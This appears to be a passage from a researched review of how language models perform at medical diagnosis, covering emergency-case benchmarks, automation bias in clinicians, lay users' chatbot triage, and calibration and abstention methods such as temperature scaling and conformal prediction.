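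*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a test closer to emergency work, with 194 cases built from the notes of real emergency patients. Each case revealed the evidence in steps, such as an examination and then a blood result. At each step, models and emergency physicians rated how the evidence affected each of up to five diagnoses. The models were DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since surpassed all of them.

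To measure agreement, the researchers used a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / 4

Here i is the physicians' rating and j is the model's. O is how often each pair of ratings occurred, and E is how often it would occur by chance. A one-step disagreement counts a quarter as much as a model rating of −2 when the physicians gave +2. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.69.

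Two physicians working independently gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so no model could be expected to match them all. Their final rankings of the diagnoses agreed better, with a correlation of 0.77. The best correlation between a model and the physicians' consensus was 0.63, for GPT-5.2. The gap may be wider than it looks, because a consensus is usually easier to match than one person's opinion. Extended reasoning left GPT-5.2's scores about the same and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly worse at ranking the diagnoses. Claude with extended reasoning also changed its assessment of a diagnosis far more often, 737 times compared with 418.

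GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning named the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, and in up to 88% when it also received the physicians' explanations. Mehandru and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the models have the medical knowledge but have trouble weighing it. The gains are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because some explanations nearly reveal the answer. One explanation, for example, is that abdominal tenderness makes pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis.

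The study also had the models plan care for a larger set of emergency patients. GPT-5.2 succeeded on a combined measure of diagnosis and the decision to admit for 87% of the sicker group, but only 37% of the less ill. The researchers suggest that models may suit "worst-first" reasoning. However, a model that recommended admitting nearly everyone would produce the same pattern. Such a model would do only half of an emergency clinician's job, because it would flag possible dangers but not rule them out.

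### A model and two doctors on 76 emergency patients

The best-known comparison on real patients is also by Brodeur and colleagues. They took the records of 76 patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, at three points in each patient's care. Two attending physicians and two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them. A list passed if it included the true diagnosis or something very close.

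| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding worked, because the markers nearly always said they couldn't tell a model's list from a doctor's. At triage, o1 got the diagnosis right for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission, the difference was two patients.

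Both physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, so the result doesn't show that o1 beat emergency doctors. Two physicians are also too few to represent a profession. The score is based on finding the true diagnosis, while emergency care, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, is more about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next.

A smaller experiment in the same paper directly tested whether o1-preview named dangerous conditions. Three physicians had checked a list of can't-miss diagnoses for each of 20 teaching cases, and the researchers counted how many of those diagnoses the model named from the triage information. Two cases had no can't-miss diagnosis, which left 18. The paper's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method.

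In the median case, o1-preview named 92% of the can't-miss diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. With 18 cases, a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The lower quartile was 62%, so in about a quarter of the cases the model left out more than a third of the can't-miss diagnoses.

On the same set of cases, o1-preview got a perfect score for written reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. According to Jiang and colleagues, that scale measures how well a clinician documents reasoning. The model's clear advantage was therefore in presentation, and there was no clear winner in the part of the experiment that came closest to measuring missed diagnoses. Anyone who judged safety by how well the answers were argued would have overestimated the difference between the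 model and the physicians.

### Two readings of the written cases

There is plenty of evidence that models now match or exceed physicians on written cases. Besides the emergency records, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis for 78% of 143 difficult published cases, and it beat a physician baseline on 101 of them. NEJM Clinician reports that AMIE, a medical model from Google, listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians on over 300 such cases, even though the physicians had test results that AMIE lacked. These are older models, and there's little reason to think newer ones would do worse.

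*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, an allenlimd blog post that includes a letter about the study, challenges the size of o1's advantage, arguing that five of the six experiments rely on physicians' scores from earlier publications, with different cases and graders. The objection about graders is fair, but the one about cases is partly wrong because several experiments reused the cases that the earlier physicians had answered. o1 still led at triage in the emergency experiment, which avoids both problems.

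A more serious limit is that someone else had already gathered the information. When a record includes "no leg swelling", a clinician thought to check the leg and wrote down the result. The model and the two physicians in Boston started from that work. The comparison was fair for a second opinion on paper, but it left out what doctors normally add by examining and questioning the patient. A person who types a symptom into a chatbot has no such record to give it.

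Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, an independent expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that the task was to list diagnoses for a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted there, objects that the study doesn't analyse which patients the model misdiagnosed. If its errors were mostly in older people or those with unusual symptoms, the 67% average wouldn't show it.

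The Boston results can be consistent with those of Rao and colleagues, whose models struggled when they had little information, according to Mass General Brigham. In Boston, o1 also did worse at triage, when there was the least information, than it did later on. But the doctors did worse at triage too, and o1's lead over them was largest then. Rao and colleagues did not compare their models with doctors.

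The evidence for having a doctor consult a model after examining a patient is encouraging, but there is much less evidence on whether a model could replace the examination.

### Why a combined list can be better than either

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested whether doctors and models diagnose more accurately together. They used vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online collection of cases, and language models from 2024 or earlier. The data covered more than 2,100 vignettes and over 40,000 diagnoses, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Adding one model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding one doctor to a group of models. The Max Planck Society reports in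 *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that the benefit was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers.

The likely reason is that doctors and models fail on partly different patients. Suppose a doctor and a model each leave the clot off the list for 4 of 20 patients who have one. If they miss the same four, combining their lists doesn't help. If their errors are independent, both miss the clot in only 0.8 patients on average (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that in many cases where the models failed completely, doctors knew the right diagnosis and often ranked it first. Even the weakest model improved the doctors' results. A second model may add less than a doctor would, since Wind and colleagues found that models often make the same dangerous mistake.

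Merging the lists can push a dangerous condition down the ranking. One possible rule gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and adds the points across five lists. If all five put muscle strain first, four put rib inflammation second, and the fifth puts pleurisy second and the clot third, muscle strain gets 5 points and the clot gets 1/3. The group's top diagnosis is probably right, but the clot, the one useful warning, comes last. A safer rule would keep any dangerous condition that anyone named until someone ruled it out. This would produce more false alarms, and the overall accuracy figures don't show whether the added safety would justify them.

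Zöller and colleagues also combined separate answers in a simulation. In a clinic, a doctor who has already read the model's answer may no longer give an independent one.

### Which disagreements deserve a second look?

Most disagreements need little attention. The emergency physicians in ER-Reason gave different ratings almost half the time, and it matters little whether a doctor or a model ranks muscle strain above an inflamed rib joint. A disagreement deserves a second look when only the clinician or only the model names a dangerous condition or advises escalation, and nobody can identify a finding that rules out the danger.

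If the model names a clot and the doctor hasn't, the doctor should check what made a clot unlikely. A normal D-dimer in a low-risk patient may rule it out, but rib tenderness does not. If the doctor suspects a clot and the model leaves it out, the doctor shouldn't drop it for that reason, however confident the model is. The doctor may have seen a swollen leg that wasn't mentioned in the text the model received.

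The evidence for this rule is indirect. Zöller and colleagues' results suggest that a doctor and a model can catch each other's errors, and the script concordance results are a reason to distrust a model that dismisses a diagnosis because of one finding. Neither set of results shows how many missed diagnoses the rule would prevent in practice.

The burden of a second look depends on what it involves. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of them with a dangerous condition, Claude Opus 5.5 would raise about 271 false alarms. Suppose the doctor overlooks three of the 20 and the model flags all three. If one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, finding those three justifies 147 false alarms, so scanning everyone the model flags would do more harm than good. Checking the record again or asking one more question would be worthwhile if the burden was less than about half that of an unnecessary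 scan.

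## What does a confident wrong answer do to the person who reads it?

Suppose a doctor suspects a clot in the traveller's swollen leg, then dismisses it because a model answers "muscle strain, 95%". This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against one's own evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* points out that clinicians may also fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A doctor who hadn't yet thought of a clot may never do so after reading an answer that leaves it out.

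The problem is older than chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs.

### When researchers made the machine wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

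Whether advice is correct may matter more than whether it is labelled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A confident colleague can also mislead a doctor, but an AI can give the same wrong answer in thousands of clinics.

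In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice that an image model is biased. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each case. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 without.

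In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, predictions from the standard model, shown with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent the harm. If the two effects simply averaged out, a model that was biased for more than about 28% of patients would do more harm than good. These were image models with visual explanations, and the survey ended in January 2023. A language model's written explanations might be easier to check or more persuasive.

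### Doctors who consult a language model

Language models seem to help doctors somewhat when nobody tampers with the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarises the randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with a model than with conventional resources, whether the model gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the model did not clearly do better than the model alone.

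An average improvement can hide cases in which a doctor abandoned the right answer because of the model's advice. A trial can isolate that harm by planting errors in the advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this kind with ChatGPT-4o. One group of physicians receives recommendations that contain errors, and the other receives error-free ones. All the physicians have training in AI and may choose whether to consult the model.

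Another approach is to study the errors a system makes on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. In the test with physicians, it ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

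The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer against a wrong one from CORA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
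| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first row, so a physician who ignored its supported answers would have made more mistakes overall. But the harm from abandoning one correct melanoma diagnosis could outweigh the benefit of dozens of corrections.

It's less clear that the citations caused physicians to change their minds. Nobody assigned supportive citations at random, and a physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. The groups given wrong advice were also small, so the 35% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%.

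Giving up a right answer for an AI's wrong one can look rare or common depending on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more or less than 25% of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Of 560 assessments made with AI advice, 38 (7%) went from right to wrong because of the advice, and 29 went from wrong to right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of all 736 decisions (2%), but in 35% of the 48 cases where this could have happened. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent in the tissue study, but when they occurred, it made the experts' estimates worse.

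### A ranked list and a single answer

The format of the answer may also affect how readily doctors follow a mistake. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. A control group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

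Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The ranked list raised it by 2.5 points, which could be chance. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave it anyway in 63% of cases if the reasons were sound and 80% if they weren't. The rates were 25% and 31% with a single wrong diagnosis, and 30% with wrong step-by-step reasoning.

A full differential diagnosis may not protect against a miss. In three of the seven cases where the top entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, but a doctor still has to read past the first entry to find it.

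GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are more convincing than others. Its top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in the list format, five in the single-answer format and four in the step-by-step format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. That format may therefore have helped mainly by making GPT-4 itself more accurate.

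*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians who received a biased answer about a rare blood disease usually did no better on their second attempt at the diagnosis, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help on the third. They also rated those answers lower, so they seem to have sensed a problem but couldn't correct it.

### A good argument for the wrong diagnosis

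Song and colleagues (August 2026) examined how the quality of a model's argument affects radiologists. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from chest imaging (AuntMinnie, *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). They worked first alone and then with one of two models (*Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by the vendor RT Medical).

GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, received the images themselves and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the whole improvement to the written descriptions, but the models also differed. GPT-4o was still useful here because it gave many wrong answers in fluent prose.

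Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). If readers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions with a mediocre rationale, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to about 42%. In one case, a lump in the front of a woman's chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

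Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Readers with more confidence in themselves were also less likely to accept one, but the effect was smaller (0.80). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study of brain scans in which a language model helped less experienced readers most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally. The people a model helps most are therefore often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

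High model confidence was associated with good use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), and the association was weaker among experts. This doesn't show that readers should see the model's confidence, because the researchers varied the model rather than its confidence. A confident answer is more likely to be right, at least when the models compared differ this much, and readers need little skill to benefit from accepting a right answer.

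### Where patients lose the answer

Members of the public have much less knowledge to check an answer against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. The ten scenarios included a pulmonary embolism and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

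The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people who used the models, and was also more likely to name a condition on the doctors' "red flag" list of serious possibilities.

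The answer disappeared in two stages.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. Some people asked a narrow question, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. The models also gave weight to irrelevant details, such as "Saudi Arabia" in one user's message.

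The second loss was larger. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about half of those mentions led to a correct final answer. A traveller in this position might read "pulmonary embolism" and still write down "muscle strain". On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 at the end, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

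The model's tone played some part in these decisions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That impression may be a poor guide to whether the advice is right. In the haemorrhage scenario, two people described the symptoms in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Better communication wouldn't have solved everything, because the models were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions. Given the full scenario, they chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. Their users chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

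Newer models know more and may ask better questions, so the 2024 percentages shouldn't be applied to them. One of the researchers, a general practitioner, argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that later triage studies suggest the same problems remain. But tests like that of ChatGPT Health used prepared vignettes, so they can't show whether people still leave out symptoms or overlook the right diagnosis. Simulated patients wouldn't settle the question either. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

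The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to read a long answer carefully.

### What a reader can tell from an explanation

A reader who sees only text has to guess how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those guesses with the model's token probability. They showed 301 adults in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the token probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

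The researchers define the *calibration gap* as how much less closely people's estimates match the model's real accuracy than its token probabilities do. The *discrimination gap* is how much worse people are than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all long superseded, on general knowledge and school or professional subjects rather than on questions about patients.

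The token probabilities separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 for the first two models and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers got almost none of it from the explanations.

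In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. People's confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

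This fits the radiologists' response to well-written rationales, but the participants here were mostly laypeople who didn't know the subjects. They agreed with the model in 82% of multiple-choice responses. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. People who expect a chatbot to be right most of the time will look more overconfident on these questions than they would in everyday use.

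Finally, the researchers simulated a model whose wording reflects its token probability by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. Both gaps narrowed. A model could therefore warn readers in ordinary words, as long as something reliable determines which words it uses.

### One delayed diagnosis

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who used ChatGPT to assess their own symptoms. The patient had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain that is often a warning sign of a stroke. The patient relied on ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis, which significantly delayed treatment.

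A single case can show that this sequence of events happens outside experiments, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people with the same symptoms asked a chatbot and went to hospital as a result. Doctors are also more likely to publish a harmful case than an uneventful one. The word "caused" in the title is hard to justify, since people also ignored such attacks before chatbots existed, and this patient might have waited anyway. Further case reports would be more informative if they included the exact question, the model and its full answer, because investigators could then check whether the model missed the condition or the patient overlooked a warning.

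### Does it help to show the confidence?

Showing doctors a confidence signal can help them reject a model's errors, but the best evidence comes from a signal produced by something other than that model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint that shares some authors with *Trust or Verify?*, reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

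The treatment group saw ChatGPT's recommendations along with a warning, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

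The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the light had far more errors to flag than it would in a clinic with a good model. The errors were also planted, which probably made them easier for other models to detect than the mistakes that models make on their own. Wind and colleagues found that models sometimes make the same mistake, and a warning based on agreement could show green for those errors.

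A model's own stated confidence is a weaker candidate. Steyvers and colleagues showed that readers respond to expressions of certainty, so a confidence figure would probably help them if it separated right answers from wrong ones. But the models that Omar and colleagues tested stated almost as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so displaying their figures would give a doctor little reason to doubt the wrong answers. If a model attaches 95% to nearly every answer, showing the traveller's doctor "95%" beside "muscle strain" can only make the error more convincing.

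Clinicians may miss even a good warning if they see so many that they stop reading them, a problem called *alert fatigue*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a language-model tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in Nairobi. Penda had already tried reminders based on fixed rules, which could not cover the variety of patients its clinicians see, and then an earlier language-model assistant. That assistant brought some improvements in care, but Penda concluded that the tool had to intervene at key decisions without causing alert fatigue. If a tool shows a red light for every uncertain case of muscle strain, clinicians may overlook the red light for a patient who has a clot.

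## What reduces confident misses, and at what cost?

Warnings like the traffic light don't change the model's answer. Other remedies change the probabilities, withhold the answer or override the advice. The model can rank the traveller's clot low, leave it off the list, or name it but give advice that doesn't account for it. Few remedies help with more than one of these failures.

### Dividing the scores by a constant

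*Temperature scaling* divides all of an image classifier's raw scores by the same constant, the temperature, before the classifier turns them into probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended it in 2017 as a simple fix for overconfident classifiers. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on cases with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.

Suppose a classifier has only two options, and "benign" scores 3 points higher than "embolism". The probability of "benign" at temperature T is:

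P(benign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3/T))

Without scaling (T = 1), the model's probabilities are 95.3% for benign and 4.7% for embolism. Dividing its raw scores by 2 (T = 2) changes them to 81.8% and 18.2%. "Benign" still ranks first, so a screen that displays only the top diagnosis still doesn't show the embolism. But the probability of embolism is now above 12.5%, the action threshold implied by Cortico's penalties, so a doctor who sees both figures and uses that threshold would order a test.

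The doctor could have got the same result by lowering the threshold. With two options, dividing by 2 replaces the odds of an embolism with their square root, so a threshold of 12.5% (odds of 1 to 7) after scaling selects the same patients as a threshold of 2% (1 to 49) before it. Scaling lets the doctor base the threshold on the harm of misses and false alarms, without guessing how overconfident the model is, but it doesn't separate sick patients from healthy ones any better.

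Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by the same constant, called the temperature, for every patient. If the model is overconfident about older patients and underconfident about younger ones, no single temperature corrects both. Temperature scaling also can't add a condition that isn't among the model's options, because that condition has no score to divide.

### Rewarding honest confidence

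A chatbot's stated confidence is text, so developers can also train the model to write better figures. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, did this with a small version of MedGemma that writes chest X-ray reports. Their method, ConRad, has the model rate each report from 0 to 10 and then rewards it as follows:

reward = λ × [s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

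Here p is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, s is an automated score for how well the report matches a radiologist's, and λ sets the size of the reward. If reports of a certain kind have an average quality of 0.3 and λ = 1, stating 90% confidence earns −1.64 on average and stating 30% earns −0.61, so the model earns the most when its stated confidence matches the reports' average quality.

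Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.642 to 0.106 and raised the correlation between confidence and quality from 0.14 to 0.43. The correlation is better evidence of improvement, because a model can get a low calibration error by giving every report the same low rating. The reports' average quality was only about 0.25, so rating every report 3 out of 10 would give an error of about 0.05 but could not raise the correlation.

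A second version rated the model's confidence in each sentence. The reference reports supported 42% of the model's 6,317 sentences. The share was 56% among the 2,106 sentences rated 8 or higher, and 64% among the 53 rated 10, the highest confidence. Keeping only those 53 removed so many correct findings that the overall quality score fell from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore suggest flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead of deleting them.

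ConRad is designed to train only the confidence scores, without changing the report. If the report never mentions a collapsed lung, there is no sentence about it to flag. A low score for the whole report might still make a radiologist look again, but that score is a weak signal. When three raters checked 50 reports, the model's confidence separated acceptable reports from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61.

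### A guarantee for the average patient

*Conformal prediction* produces a list of possible diagnoses for each patient and guarantees that the list will include the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as at least 95%. The developer runs the model on solved cases, notes the probability it gave each correct diagnosis, and finds a cut-off that about 95% of those probabilities reach. For a new patient, every diagnosis at or above the cut-off goes on the list. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists are longer.

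But the 95% is an average over all patients. Of the 1,000 patients with chest pain in the earlier example, 980 have a benign cause and 20 have a clot. If every patient's list contains only "benign", the lists are right for 98% of patients and meet the guarantee, but they leave out all 20 clots.

A developer can instead require that the list include embolism for at least 95% of patients who have one, using only solved embolism cases to set the cut-off. This takes at least 19 such cases. With fewer, the guarantee requires listing embolism for everyone. Suppose a hospital has 20 solved embolism cases, and Model B gave 16 of them a 16% chance of embolism and the other four 0.4%. A 95% guarantee then requires a cut-off of 0.4%, which puts embolism on all 1,000 patients' lists. A 75% guarantee allows a cut-off of 16%, which puts it on only 100. The method can guarantee a high rate of listing for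 rare dangerous conditions, but if the model separates patients poorly, it also lists the condition for many patients who don't have it.

*Selective prediction* decides for each patient whether to use the model's answer or abstain. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) describes a method that can limit harm from the answers used in two ways. It can cap the average harm per patient, including patients for whom the model abstained, or the average harm per answer used.

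Suppose a missed clot counts as 1 unit of harm and everything else as 0, with a cap of 2%. A system that answers "benign" for only 50 of 1,000 patients, and misses a clot in 20 of them, meets a cap on overall harm (20 in 1,000) even though 40% of its answers are misses. Bai and Jin warn about this and recommend capping harm per answer instead when a system should handle only low-risk cases. A 2% cap per answer is still too loose, because Model A could meet it by answering "benign" for all 1,000 patients and missing every clot.

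A cap of 0.5% per answer works better with Model B. Its 900 lower-risk patients include four clots, or 0.44%, so the system can answer for them and send the other 100 to a doctor, who then sees 16 of the 20 clots. Model A would have to refer everyone. (This ignores the safety margin that a real system needs because it estimates risk from a limited number of solved cases.)

These guarantees also assume that new patients come from the same population as the solved cases. Bai and Jin extend their method to handle a different mix of patients, provided that patients with the same features still have the same risk. This extension wouldn't cover the hospital in the earlier example, where clots became more common among people with the same symptoms.

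*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a critical essay written partly by employees of the company Atman Labs, describes a study of an autonomous primary care system used in practice. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases above a confidence threshold and 87.0% of those below it. The threshold was a useful filter because it withheld 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the correct one, but most of the answers it withheld agreed with the clinician. The study also excluded patients whose diagnosis was broadly uncertain, who are the most likely to need such a filter.

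A filter that flags low-confidence answers misses any error the model makes with high confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, all 23 under-triaged emergencies had high confidence ratings, so a rule that referred every answer without one would have caught none of them.

### Can a model say "I don't know"?

A developer can also let the model decide when to abstain, instead of applying an external threshold. MetaMedQA, a benchmark that Griot and colleagues published in 2025, tests this with medical questions, some of which have no correct option and some of which nobody could answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) ran the benchmark's 1,373 questions on the two models that Nazzal had tested on dementia cases. Newer models have superseded both.

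| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC of confidence, right against wrong answers | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that a question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The larger model did much better on every measure. Its AUROC of 0.82 suggests that stated confidence may no longer be as uninformative as it was in 2024 models. But it failed to notice a missing answer about a third of the time, and its average confidence in wrong answers was still high.

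In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of an option to abstain affects whether models choose it. They took questions from three medical collections, replaced the correct answer with that option, and gave the questions to 17 models. The newest was GPT-5.2, which later models have replaced. The hardest questions came from the Clinical Challenges in the journal *JAMA*, which describe a patient and ask what to do next.

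In these cases, with three wrong options still available, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. When the option for abstaining was "I don't know", it chose that only 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", 20%. Random guessing would pick the abstention option 25% of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" in 30% of cases.

As in the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, some of the drop may be reasonable, because a model that has worked out the unlisted answer can't truthfully say it doesn't know. But that doesn't justify picking a wrong treatment, which the models usually did instead.

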